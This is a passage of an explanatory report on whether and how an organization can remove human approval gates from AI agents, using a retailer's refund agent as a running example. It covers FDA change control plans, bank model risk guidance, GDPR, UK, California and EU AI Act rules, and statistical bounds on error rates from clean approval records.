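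DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the burden of checking AI output the "verification tax" and predicts that most organizations will have a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI tools. According to InfoQ's (2026) description of the report, a larger volume of faster-moving code can overwhelm both manual review gates and release pipelines. DORA announced in September 2026 that it would not run its annual survey this year (Circei, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, 2026), so its survey will not test these predictions soon.

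*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey by the software company JetBrains in which teams described pressure on reviews and worries about reliability. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the number of code changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled with AI assistance, and that the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back.

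The refund desk has the same volume problem, but the software industry's solution works poorly there. Engineers can relax manual review because automated tests catch many bad changes before release and rollbacks undo many of the rest. Automated tests cannot determine whether a customer's lamp really arrived broken, and the retailer cannot roll back a refund once the customer has the money.

### Authorizing future changes to medical devices

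The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a harder version of the problem because it has to authorize changes to AI systems before anyone knows how the changed systems will behave. Manufacturers of many medical devices need FDA authorization before they sell a device and again before they modify it significantly, so a manufacturer that regularly retrains its software might have to file repeated submissions. To avoid this, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, describing a bounded set of future changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each.

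FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them, including how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update
- an assessment of their impact, covering benefits, risks and how the method keeps those risks under control

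Suppose a device flags possible bleeding on brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a second make of scanner and release the new version if it misses no more bleeds than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as detecting tumors as well, goes back to the FDA for ordinary review.

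A standard change fixes the steps in advance. The FDA's approach also fixes a test that the result must pass, which suits an AI system better because the same retraining steps can produce a better or worse model. The retailer's change request covers only the current model, so any replacement would send the class back for approval. The retailer could instead adopt a plan that automatically admits a new model if it makes no more errors than the old one on a stored set of past claims. It would need to know the right answers for those claims, but at present it has only a record of what staff accepted.

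These plans are a better guide to changes after a reclassification than to the reclassification itself. The FDA expects planned modifications not to change the device's intended use. Switching a device from advising a doctor to acting without one probably would change it, and that switch is the closer parallel to removing an approval gate. The plans also depend on an outside reviewer, because the FDA can reject a test that is too easy before the manufacturer relies on it. The retailer has no regulator to review its plan, so someone inside the company but independent of the refund desk would have to do so.

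## Model risk management in banks

Large banks employ independent reviewers, which the retailer lacks, who can demand changes to a model that prices loans or flags fraud. These reviewers are part of model risk management, which US regulators set out in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026. Neither text applies to retailers, and SR 26-2 excludes AI agents. Under SR 26-2, though, a bank that puts an existing model to a new use should reassess the model's limits and the controls around it, a principle that closely fits the manager's request.

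### Risk from the model and risk from its use

Bank guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. Model risk is the potential for a model to cause financial harm, including through decisions based on its output.

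The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) separates a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its assumptions, complexity and data quality. Materiality depends on the model's exposure (how much its output affects the bank's business) and its purpose (what the bank uses the output for). A complicated model that forecasts queues at branches might therefore be immaterial, while a simple one that sets lending limits might be material.

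An accurate model can still be very risky if a bank misapplies it. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict mortgage defaults among salaried employees, then starts using it for self-employed borrowers. The model hasn't changed, but nobody has tested it on the new borrowers. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, the agencies recommend that it consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and review whether existing controls can manage the resulting risk.

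### Why removing the approver is a new use

The refund agent's output is currently a recommendation that a member of staff reviews, so a wrong proposal costs money only if the reviewer also misses the error. If the retailer grants the manager's request, the same output would become a payment without review, and every wrong proposal within the limits would cost money.

Staff accepted the last 1,000 proposals without a rejection or edit, so the manager could rightly point out that automatic payment would have sent out the same refunds. But the reviewers may be useful mostly in bad weeks, such as during a wave of fraud or after a faulty software update, and the retailer can learn little about those from a run of ordinary weeks.

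Removing a human approver probably counts as a new use under the guidance, even though the refunds, customers and amounts stay the same and the agencies never give it as an example. The agencies define exposure by how significant the output is to business decisions, and an output that settles a decision is more significant than one that informs it. If removing the approver did not count as a new use, a company could move a model from advice to full control without anyone reviewing it again, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the principle.

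The review of existing controls may reveal more than the further analysis does. Reviewers do useful work that isn't written into the approval step. They might notice that five claims came from the same address or that a particular lamp keeps arriving broken, or they might refer a suspicious customer to the fraud team. This work would stop when the approvals do, and the manager's change request covers only limits, access and reversal. Before removing the approval step, the retailer should ask the reviewers what else they do and decide who or what will do it afterwards.

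### The control cycle at the refund desk

Banks manage model risk through a cycle that starts with an inventory of the models they are developing or using. The inventory should contain enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. An inventory that listed only the retailer's agents would not show that the gate had been removed, so it would also need an entry for each action class and its status.

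How much work a bank should put into the rest of the cycle depends on the model's materiality. If the bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to keep it on the list and watch for conditions that would make it material. The retailer might reasonably treat automatic $5 credits for late deliveries that way. The manager's class is larger. Each refund is small, but at 2,000 a week, the total paid without review could reach just under $5.2 million a year.

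Banks generally validate a model before its first use. When an agent is reclassified, the sensible equivalent is to validate it before its first automatic payment, even if it has been proposing refunds for a year. Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, its assumptions and the evidence from its development. This is difficult with a language model because nobody can fully trace how it reached a decision. The agencies accept that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing them with other models may be more practical. The retailer could run a second model on the same claims and have someone investigate every disagreement.

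The agencies recommend that banks validate models bought from vendors and evaluate any customization, even though banks often cannot see the vendor's code, data or methods. At the retailer, the customization is the agent's instructions and tools. Staff can test how the whole agent handles claims without seeing inside the model.

An urgent need may justify using a model before validation is finished. Sound practice is then to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. If a holiday rush overwhelmed the refund desk, the retailer could allow automatic refunds under a much lower weekly cap while validation continued. It would have to make sure the validation was finished, so that the temporary arrangement did not become permanent through neglect.

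The next step, outcomes analysis, compares a model's output with what happened in the real world. A lender, for example, eventually learns which borrowers repaid. The main weakness in the manager's evidence is that it includes no outcomes. The retailer's record of 1,000 acceptances only compares the agent's judgment with the reviewers' judgment. To get outcomes, staff would have to establish whether the lamp was broken, perhaps by asking for it back, or whether the parcel was missing, by checking with the courier. This is slow and costs money, so the retailer would do it for a sample. The agencies also note that outcomes analysis can evaluate expert judgment where a model's design relies heavily on it. Here it would test the reviewers as well as the agent.

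Monitoring continues after approval because products, customers and markets change. If a model's performance falls outside the range the bank has set, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model, or add an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. At the refund desk, an overlay might send every claim about one courier back to staff until the courier fixes its tracking. But much of the information for monitoring comes from the people who use a model. While staff approve refunds, each edit or rejection is a warning that the model may be wrong. Once refunds are automatic, no one routinely reads the output, so the retailer loses these warnings just when errors become more expensive, and depends on the sample checks after payment.

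The agencies also recommend assessing risk across models, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions. If the refund agent and a store-credit agent both relied on one courier's delivery records, an error in those records could make both pay out wrongly on the same day, and validating each agent separately might not catch it.

### Effective challenge

Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by people who have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get it changed. It applies throughout the model's life cycle, from development to monitoring.

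The retailer would have trouble finding knowledge, independence and authority together in its most obvious candidates. The engineer who maintains the agent understands the software but may know little about refund fraud. An experienced reviewer knows the claims well but reports to the manager who wants the change, and may also worry about losing work to the agent. An outside consultant is independent, but the manager can ignore the consultant's report. A fraud analyst in the finance department might do better, provided that the retailer's rules let the analyst block the change.

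SR 26-2 is flexible about how a bank arranges this. The agencies consider the rigor of a validation more important than the validators' place in the organization, but warn about conflicts of interest between groups that develop models and groups that validate them. Internal auditors assess whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, and generally don't repeat the validation. In the refund case, an auditor would ask whether the fraud analyst had the data and time to object, and what happened to any objections.

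### The US position since April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and all three agencies issued the replacement. The OCC's version, Bulletin 2026-13, also rescinded a handbook for examiners, a 1997 document on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

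The federal model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote that excludes them adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance leaves out. A US bank with a refund agent therefore has no federal model risk guidance written for that agent, but still has to decide how to control it.

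Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. But they reserve the right to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management.

In April the agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence and opinions from the industry, which can lead to new guidance. In May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

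State officials have moved in the other direction. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

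### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On November 4, 2026, less than seven months after excluding agents from its model risk guidance, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate them. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is misleading, because the document is about ordinary AI systems and not about machines that surpass human intelligence. The OCC uses the term, following an executive order, for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It adds that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since Bulletin 2026-13 covers the rest. (The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.)

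The framework's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, with tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC suggests that banks may classify risk by those consequences, the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency", meaning how far the system acts in place of a person. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

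This is a better basis for judging the manager's request than the definition of a model in SR 26-2. Under that definition, a rules-based program that issued refunds might not count as a model, however much money it could move. Under the framework, removing the approver would directly raise the refund agent's risk because it transfers agency and reduces oversight, even though the software stays the same.

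The OCC includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use:

- the consequences of the decision, including the effect on customers and finances
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the system's autonomy and the scope of its permissions
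- the sensitivity of the data and the system's provenance
- how well people can explain its output
- its connections with other systems

These factors conflict at the refund desk. Each refund is small, the data are not especially sensitive and the permissions are narrow, but autonomy would rise and the retailer cannot easily recover a payment. A bank could defend a low or medium classification, and the framework's wording leaves that choice to the bank.

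The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. A human in the loop approves each output or action before it takes effect, as at an approval gate. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right level of involvement may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, and the number and reversibility of its actions.

The words "practical ability" matter a great deal for refunds. If a supervisor reads a report of automatic refunds each morning, the money has already gone, so the supervisor could stop the next day's refunds but not the ones in the report. The manager might describe this change as a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control, but it is closer to an audit. The description would be fair if the payment system held each refund for a day so that the supervisor could cancel the doubtful ones.

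The OCC says some of its model risk management principles may be instructive for agents if banks adapt them. According to Morrison Foerster, the scope, frequency and independence of this work may vary with the consequences, the system's rate of change, its non-determinism, and its dependence on outside models or models that are continuously updated. A non-deterministic agent can produce different outputs from the same input, so it might pay a claim on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. Testers should therefore run the same claim several times, because one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next. Continuous updating is a problem for any fixed review schedule, because the vendor may replace a model in the summer that the bank validated in the spring.

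The framework doesn't set a procedure for raising an agent's autonomy, but its provisions on material changes are close to one. Before deployment and again after a material change, a bank may reassess the agent's risk and document its intended and excluded uses, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Removing an approval gate changes both the human review and the level of autonomy, so it would probably count as material. The bank's inventory may link the documented boundaries to an owner, and a designated authority may approve the agent at important stages of its life.

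A bank may test an agent more broadly, rigorously, frequently or independently when its use is more material. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, such as a software fault that multiplies refunds. For more autonomous uses, the bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and keep the service running without it.

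Nearly all of these provisions use "may" or "could", and none binds a bank. The framework sets no supervisory expectations, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC still expects banks to operate safely, soundly and lawfully, whatever technology they use. Morrison Foerster points out that the document shows what examiners may consider. A bank that expects an examiner to ask how it decided to remove an approval gate therefore has a practical reason to document its reasoning.

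### Britain, Canada and Singapore

SS1/23, the model risk principles of the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, took effect in May 2024 and applies to firms with permission to calculate capital requirements using internal models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so an AI system that produces a judgment rather than a number fits more easily than it does in the US text. It does not exclude generative or agentic AI. Firms sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and independent validators provide effective challenge.

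Canada's Guideline E-23 deals with autonomy more directly, listing a model's level of autonomy among the factors that an institution can use to rate its risk. A Canadian bank that removed an approval gate would therefore have a reason to revisit the rating, and a higher rating would bring stricter controls. The guideline covers AI models at all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The country's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027.

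The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) put guidelines on AI risk out for consultation in November 2025, written with both AI agents and older kinds of AI in mind. MAS proposed that institutions assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, and that they have controls for human oversight and change management. Removing the gate at the refund desk would barely change impact or complexity, but it would sharply increase reliance.

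### Whether model risk methods suit agents

Critics of applying these methods to agents argue that the methods were built for a different kind of system. Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* argues that SR 26-2 assumes a person decides what to do with a model's output, whereas an agent acts on its own, so validators would have to check whether its actions stayed within policy. The post also argues that the guidance has no concept of tool use. An agent might call fifteen programming interfaces, write to two databases and send three emails while producing what a bank would record as a single output.

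The first argument is overstated. Banks have long used models that decline suspicious card payments within a fraction of a second, without anyone reviewing each one, and model risk teams have validated those models. The second argument is much stronger. A fraud model produces a score, and a validator can compare thousands of scores with later reports of fraud. Comparing only an agent's results would miss cases where it reached the right result by a harmful route, for example by refunding the correct amount after emailing the customer's details to the wrong address.

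According to a summary in StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says*, Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, argues that forcing AI into existing categories such as model risk, software or third-party risk creates dangerous blind spots. He also argues that human approval leads to fatigue and false security, and that banks should build guardrails into the agent's design. At the refund desk, the equivalent is the payment system's $50 limit, which would allow a false $40 claim as well as an honest one, so the retailer would still need some way to test the agent's judgment.

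Others see less need for new methods. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that AI may be moving too quickly for definitive guidance but insists that banks still have to deal with the risks. Stanley's position matches the footnote in SR 26-2, though neither specifies which methods a bank should use.

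Much of the disagreement depends on how broad the agent's authority is. Model risk methods need a defined use so that a validator knows what to test. "Refund under $50 to the original card" is a defined use with one consequential action, and the steps from inventory to monitoring carry over to it fairly well. An agent that can operate a whole computer has no comparable boundary, and validating it for one task provides little evidence about the next. The critics are probably right about agents of that kind, which is another reason to grant autonomy class by class.

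Accountability is difficult in either case. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* assigns governance of agents to every existing function, from procurement to internal audit, then challenges banks to name the individual, not the committee, who is accountable for each agent in a critical process. The retailer can do that, since its change request names the refund desk manager as owner. But the manager also requested the change, so naming an owner does not provide effective challenge.

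## Where the law requires a human decision

Before the retailer weighs evidence about its refund agent, it needs to know whether it can legally remove the human approver. Data protection law and the EU AI Act are binding and cover both banks and retailers, unlike the bank guidance, which was mostly advisory and did not cover retailers. These laws probably allow the retailer to automate $40 refunds. Removing the approver from credit refusals or job rejections might be unlawful, or lawful only if the people affected could have a person reconsider the result.

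### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes about people by machine alone. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions, all of which must hold for the article to apply:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan.
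- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention.

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as an individual right, but the Court of Justice of the EU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. A company may automate a decision covered by the article only if automation is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people about the automated decision-making and give them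 meaningful information about the logic involved. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

A company whose staff have approved every credit refusal until now will struggle to use the contract exception to remove that approval gate, because it must argue that automation is necessary. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed applying the exception even where a person could make the decision. However, a draft compromise among member states dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The proposal was still on its way to the European Parliament in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

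### Approvers who follow the machine

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another formally decide. The applicant would also have trouble getting an explanation, since the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

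The ruling implies that if an approver almost always follows the agent, the agent's proposal may already be the decision in law, and the company may be breaching Article 22 even with an approval gate in place. The retailer's manager offers 1,000 acceptances in a row as evidence that approval is unnecessary. If the accepted proposals had been credit refusals, a rejected customer could use the same record to argue that no human had really made the decision.

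That argument might not succeed. The court stressed that three parties were involved, whereas a retailer with its own agent and approvers could supply the explanation itself. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. A high acceptance rate doesn't establish how an approver uses an agent's proposals, because an approver who checked every file carefully would also accept 1,000 in a row if they were all correct. EU data protection authorities look instead at what the approver does. Their guidelines on Article 22 require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count. How far the SCHUFA reasoning extends to approvers inside a single company is unsettled.

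### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now automate a significant decision without having to fit it into an exception, provided that it does four things:

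- tells the person about the decision
- lets them make representations
- lets them obtain human intervention
- lets them contest the result

Much of the old prohibition still applies to sensitive data. A company may not automate a significant decision that relies even partly on such data unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets a narrow test, which requires both a basis in contract or law and a substantial public interest. This matters most in hiring, because applications often mention a disability or trade union membership.

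Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and the company must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services, which need only give a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An approver who clicks "accept" without reading would satisfy that test but probably not the one for companies. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, also says review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

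UK ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance on March 31, 2026, so the details may still change.

### California

California's rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology", which the California Privacy Protection Agency defines as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement, so the rules don't cover a company with enough human involvement in its decisions.

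The test for human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This test is more concrete than the European and British ones, and a company can check its approval gate against it directly. A reviewer who sees only the agent's recommendation and an "approve" button would probably fail the second part.

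The duties apply to significant decisions about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A company must notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology to reach a decision about them. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Companies that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by January 1, 2027.

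### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment and for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

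Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, so a company could in principle remove an approval gate and still comply, provided the remaining oversight is effective. A weekly summary of rejections already sent would come too late to change them.

Adding a human approver also doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. In its draft guidelines, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. By the same logic, removing the approver wouldn't make the refund agent high-risk.

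The main exception is for tools that only do preparatory work. A provider can classify a recruitment tool as not high-risk if, for example, it only converts applications into a standard format and does not profile the applicants. If a company later let that tool reject applicants, this change of purpose would make the tool high-risk.

### Removing a gate as a substantial modification

A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For hiring and credit systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

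Removing an approval gate could meet that definition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes modifications to human oversight among the changes that may affect compliance, and gives the example of new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. The paper generally argues against an expansive definition, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or input, so it is unlikely to have included oversight changes because of a bias towards regulation.

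Much probably depends on what the provider planned. If the provider assessed an automatic mode and described it in the instructions, switching it on is a change the provider foresaw. The instructions may instead require a person to confirm each rejection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition of intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. If human confirmation is one of those conditions, removing it arguably modifies the intended purpose. At a minimum, the deployer would breach its duty to follow the instructions.

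However, the Act refers to a change to an AI system, and an approval step may be a staff procedure outside the system. On that reading, a company that tells its recruiters to stop checking rejections has misused the system without modifying it. The result would then depend on whether the approval step was in the software or in the staff handbook, which is hard to justify when applicants are affected in the same way.

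It is also unclear when a change to settings counts as a substantial modification. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's configuration screen to lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. This may alter the system's risks without changing its code or training data, and CERRE leaves open whether the change is substantial. It suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Such checks would also catch a company that removed its approval gates one class at a time. In May 2026, the European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on when deployers become providers.

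None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most systems already in use by then remain exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The AI Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Removing the approval gate from an older hiring system in 2028 might therefore end its exemption, while removing it in 2027 might not. That gives companies an unfortunate incentive to automate early, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies either way.

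### Three action classes

Suppose the retailer operates in the EU, the UK and California, and also uses agents to assess applications for store credit and jobs. The results of its legal check would be roughly as follows.

| | $40 refund | Credit refusal | Rejected job application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably outside Article 22 if the customer gets the full amount | Prohibited without an exception | Prohibited without an exception |
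| UK | Probably not a significant decision | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
| California | Probably not covered | Covered, unless federal financial privacy law governs the data | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk; duties from December 2, 2027 | High-risk; duties from December 2, 2027 |
| Next step | Assess the evidence | Keep the gate until the legal basis and appeal route are in place | Keep the gate until the legal basis and appeal route are in place |

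The main legal uncertainty about refunds concerns customers who don't get what they asked for. A customer who receives $40 has little to contest, but refusing a refund that consumer law requires might count as a legal effect, and Article 22 has no minimum amount. The manager's request covers payments, not refusals, but the agent also fills in the amount, so if it pays $38 on a $45 claim, it has refused $7. The retailer can largely avoid the problem by sending refusals and partial refunds to staff. It should also check whether anyone reads the claims for which the agent proposes no refund, because if nobody does, the agent is already refusing customers on its own.

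The credit agent is closest to the facts of the SCHUFA case. The retailer might rely on explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is no credit. A safer design would let the agent approve applications automatically and send every proposed refusal to a person who can see the whole file. The retailer would still need an exception for the automatic approvals, because they have legal effects by creating a contract.

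In hiring, the contract exception may be easier to use when there are very many applications. The EU authorities' guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applicants may need automated sifting to remove irrelevant applications. That argument is much weaker for a shop with sixty applicants, especially if its staff have been reading every application. The retailer may also already be a provider under the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists building an agent to sift CVs as one way an organization can become a provider. If so, the retailer could not rely on a vendor's conformity assessment and would have to judge for itself whether removing the gate requires a new assessment.

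## How much evidence a clean record gives

The retailer can probably automate small refunds lawfully, so the decision now depends on the evidence. The manager offers a run of 1,000 proposals in a row that staff accepted without edits. Suppose for now that reviewers catch every wrong proposal, so all 1,000 were correct. Even then, the run would make high error rates implausible without showing that the agent never makes mistakes. We can use basic probability to calculate which error rates it makes implausible.

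### The bound from a run without errors

Suppose the agent gets a proportion p of its proposals wrong, and one error doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that it gets n proposals in a row right is then (1 − p)^n. If its error rate were 1%, it would have only a 0.7% chance of getting 500 in a row right, so a clean run of 500 is good evidence against a 1% error rate. If its error rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 61%, so the same run is almost no evidence against that rate.

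By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 clean approvals, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6%. At 2,000 refunds a week, that means up to 12 wrong ones in an average week. With all 1,000 of the manager's approvals, the bound halves to 0.3%, or six a week.

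The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications from keyhole operations, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

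The bound is the highest error rate that a clean record leaves open, not the expected rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) points out that ten clean approvals leave open error rates as high as 25.9%. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next action is wrong would be one in 12. After 1,000 clean approvals, the same calculation gives one in 1,002. The retailer might therefore expect about two wrong refunds a week and prepare for six.

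Six wrong refunds would cost less than $300 a week, almost certainly less than paying staff to review 2,000 claims. If the assumptions behind the bound held, the manager would have a good case.

### Choosing the length of the run

The software blog tianpan.co suggests a typical rule for promoting an agent. Its error rate on actions that change data should be below 0.5%, and reviewers should override fewer than 3% of its actions, over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever comes later. But even with no errors, 500 operations are only enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.6%. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes 598 operations without an error.

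An agent with two errors in 500 operations would also meet the rule's error threshold, since its observed rate is 0.4%. Its true rate could be as high as 1.25%, or 25 wrong refunds a week. An agent with one error needs about 950 operations in total to bring the upper bound on its true rate below 0.5%.

The 30-day minimum makes the rule sufficient for busy agents. The refund desk would collect about 8,600 proposals in that time if all its refunds were in the class. The shortfall matters for an agent that handles 15 cases a day, because that agent would reach 500 soon after the 30 days ended.

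The override threshold is a more serious weakness. If reviewers correct 3% of proposals, few errors reach customers while the reviewers are there, but up to 60 a week could once they are gone. The real figure may be lower, because some overrides only reflect a reviewer's preference. The retailer should count errors in the agent's proposals before anyone corrects them.

Taneja and Weber, whose company Pheo makes software that controls agents' actions, derive the required number of consecutive approvals from the error rate an organization will tolerate. In their scheme, a rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent may need many more approvals in total. The table adds a row for 0.1% and converts each rate into weekly refunds.

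| Tolerable error rate | Clean run needed | Average approvals to reach that run, if the agent errs at exactly this rate | Wrong refunds among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | 200 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 | 100 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,000 | 2 |

A better agent needs fewer approvals to complete a run of 598. One that was wrong once in 1,000 proposals would need about 820, on average.

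A tolerable error rate can be less strict than it sounds. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 unattended actions. The retailer would do better to decide how many wrong refunds it can accept in a week, then use that number to work out the tolerable error rate and the length of the clean run it needs.

### Errors too rare for a record

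The bound also counts all errors equally. A wrong refund usually costs the retailer less than $50, but a rare fault might make the agent pay thousands of claims in an afternoon. The retailer would need about three million refunds without such a fault to show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in a million. At 2,000 refunds a week, that would take 29 years.

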